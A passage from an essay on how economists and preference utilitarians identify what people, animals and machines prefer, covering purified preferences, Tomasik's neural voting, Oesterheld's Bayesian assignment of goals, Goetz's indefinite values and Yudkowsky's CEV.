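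Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are fairly clear. If companies sell exactly the same energy and a customer picks the more expensive tariff because the prices are complicated, we can assume that she would rather have paid less. The prices rank the tariffs independently of her judgement, but there is no such ranking for snacks. In one experiment, workers chose a free snack for the following week, and were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were hungrier, even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day. The time of day when someone chooses is a poor reason to change next week's snack, but that doesn't tell us whether choosing the apple or choosing the Mars bar was the mistake.

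Hausman thinks that preferences are usually good evidence of what is good for people, because people tend to have reasonable beliefs about it, but he doesn't equate satisfying preferences with making people better off. On this view, an economist who finds that inattention affected a choice can treat the choice as weaker evidence, without claiming that the person has a hidden preference for something else. Hausman also questioned the claim that psychology gives no basis for attributing purified preferences to people. In *On the Econ within* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledged that he didn't fully endorse the approach they had criticised.

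*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An economist could ask which preferences would fit together without making the implausible assumption that an inner agent has already worked them out. But consistency alone doesn't determine the price of the mug, because a student who always valued it at $3.12 would be just as consistent as one who always valued it at $7.12.

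Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious rule, under which an economist should say that someone prefers one thing to another only if irrelevant details don't affect her choice. Suppose the same student would have given both median answers. She prefers the mug to $2 and $10 to the mug, however the experimenter words the question. For amounts between $3.12 and $7.12, the economist reports no preference. Bernheim and Rangel would also ignore choices that people make when their reasoning is impaired, which might narrow that range.

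Economists have a reason to want something like this. Thoma (2020) describes an anti-paternalist ideal in welfare economics, which includes some humility about what is in other people's interests. An economist who decides that the seller's price is the mistake relies on her own judgement as well as the student's.

### Whose preferences to count

Preference utilitarians also have to consider animals and machines. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, Tomasik (2006) asks whether a thermostat set to 22.5 degrees prefers the room to be at that temperature. He is willing to give its preference an extremely small weight. He thinks one mouse shivering for 30 seconds would probably be worse than ten million thermostats missing their targets.

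Tomasik describes decisions in brains as elections in which some neurons and larger subsystems "vote" for one action and others for another. Suppose 55 per cent of the votes are for staying up to reply to a comment online and 45 per cent are for going to sleep. A utilitarian gets the same answer whether she counts the result as a weak preference of 10 per cent for staying up or counts the votes on both sides and subtracts.

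The number of votes matters as well as the percentage on the winning side. If there are 1,000 votes about staying up and the winning side gets 55 per cent, its margin is 100 votes. If there are 10,000 votes about taking a hand out of scalding water and 98 per cent are in favour, the margin is 9,600. Satisfying the second preference therefore matters much more.

When a mind's actions don't reflect its internal evaluations, it matters which of them we count as its preferences. Tomasik imagines an artificial mind whose emotional centre signals that something is terrible, but the signal is reversed on its way to the motivational centre, so the mind tries to suffer more. He calls this a "rigged election" and would stop the suffering, because he gives priority to the emotional centre's evaluation. A milder conflict of this sort can occur in addiction, when people want a drug they don't enjoy.

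Applying this idea to a real brain requires deciding which circuits are voters and which only carry or count the votes. A circuit that weakens an emotional signal might be distorting the vote, or it might be voting for something else. This is the same problem of separating preferences from decision procedures, now at the level of individual circuits. The boundary is easy to draw in Tomasik's artificial mind because he specifies which centre has the feelings.

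Counting neurons also creates a risk of what Tomasik calls "neural authoritarianism". Suppose your neurons would on balance accept a kick in the knee in return for a trip to an amusement park, but you refuse. Tomasik's intuition is that nobody should force you to accept, and he points out that outsiders could easily be worse than you at judging what you want. He leans towards counting idealised preferences, which are what an agent would want if it were wiser and better informed. He is troubled that different ways of idealising preferences can give very different results, but thinks utilitarians should still pick a plausible one.

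Caspar Oesterheld tried to assign preferences without first deciding which objects are agents. He used cellular automata, the family of simple worlds that includes the Game of Life. Any pattern in a finite group of cells counts as a structure. For a structure s and a utility function u, he uses Bayes' rule:

P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s).

P(u) is how plausible the goal u is before considering the structure s, and it is higher for simpler goals. P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have chosen s. Dividing by P(s) makes the results add up to 1. The formula gives little weight to a goal that almost any structure would serve, such as increasing disorder, because a chooser with that goal would have had no particular reason to choose s.

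We can apply the same reasoning to the digital thermostat that lets the room's temperature drift a degree either side of 20. Suppose there are only two possible goals, with made-up probabilities.

| Possible goal | P(u) | P(s \| u) | P(u \| s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A room close to 20 degrees | 0.6 | 0.01 | 1/3 |
| A room close to 20 degrees and a long-lived heater | 0.4 | 0.03 | 2/3 |

The structure's welfare is the average of the two utilities, weighted by the last column. If a possible history of the world scores 10 for the room alone and 4 for the room and heater together, the thermostat's welfare in that history is (1/3 × 10) + (2/3 × 4) = 6. Oesterheld's utilitarian adds up these welfare figures for every structure at every moment.

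In this method, we imagine someone who chose the thermostat for a purpose, so we can get an answer without dividing the thermostat into preferences and procedures. The answer depends on how that person would choose and which goals we find plausible. Oesterheld accepts that the probabilities we assign to these choices and goals are ultimately subjective, and says there is no true utility function behind them because only the structure exists.

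Even a definite preference has no definite weight, since doubling every number in a utility function leaves the preferences unchanged but doubles their effect on the total. Oesterheld's total is also impossible to compute, and he warns that trivial agents might dominate it.

The blogger niplav (2023) thinks preference utilitarians haven't dealt properly with the problems of identifying which physical systems have preferences and locating the preferences in those systems. If behaviour is enough for a system to have preferences, then every physical system has them, and when a system is at rest, its preferences are apparently satisfied. Evolution might count as an agent too, but we don't feel obliged to use our resources to store huge amounts of DNA for its sake.

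Considering only humans doesn't solve the problem of locating preferences. niplav cites Hayden and Niv's argument that the brain may not normally use economic values. The alternative is to say that people prefer whatever they choose, which Goetz comes close to saying, but then a utilitarian can't find any unsatisfied preferences.

A utilitarian who agrees with Dennett could answer that preferences are patterns in a whole agent and don't need a location. But this makes it harder to tell which systems have preferences, since thermostats have patterns too. Despite these objections, niplav considers preference utilitarianism a very good practical compromise, especially in politics.

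### Does a missing line mean missing preferences?

Goetz argues that a mind's values are undefined outside its own body and surroundings because there is no unique way to divide the mind into propositions and algorithms. This follows only if the different divisions disagree about what the person values. They could differ in other ways and still agree on some values, just as reasonable boundaries for a mountain differ but all include the summit.

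Preferences could be similar. Nora prefers the apple to the sweet whatever positive weights we use, and the student prefers the mug to $2 under either account of her mistakes. It seems reasonable to call these facts about what they prefer. There may be no such fact about whether Nora prefers factory meat to beef, or whether the student prefers the mug to $5, because reasonable ways of dividing up their minds give different answers.

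Some of Goetz's claims fit this better than his conclusion does. He proposes that rival value systems mostly agreed in ancestral conditions, and he says that the number of value systems consistent with human values increases as agents and environments become less like the human case. If so, the divisions mostly agree about ordinary life and disagree more as we move away from it. Values would then become gradually less definite in new situations, rather than undefined as soon as anything changes.

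But this reply depends on which divisions count as reasonable. If we include one in which Fred wants the opposite of everything he seems to want and has a planner that reverses his wishes, the divisions won't agree about anything. Goetz could say that we reject this division only because of our own values, and Armstrong would partly agree.

Evidence from Fred's brain could help rule out the reversing planner, just as an experiment on Alice's brain could help show whether she was playing poker for the money.

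The examples of coffee mugs and Mars bars suggest that reasonable divisions can imply different preferences even for familiar things, when a person has never settled how much one is worth compared with another. Many preferences are still definite without a unique division, but others may be indefinite even in everyday life.

These gaps affect the projects differently. An economist can follow Bernheim and Rangel and leave some options unranked. A preference utilitarian who wants a single total has to fill the gaps or accept a range of totals. The problem is most serious for CEV, because it is meant to answer questions people have never had to face.

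Yudkowsky would require more agreement before a machine makes something happen than before it prevents something. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Under a rule like this, a machine could protect the stranger's grave without deciding whether the man really wants to look after it. But if reasonable procedures disagreed about most large changes to human life, the machine would rarely make any. Goetz would expect that result. Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely if human wishes turned out too chaotic to extrapolate.
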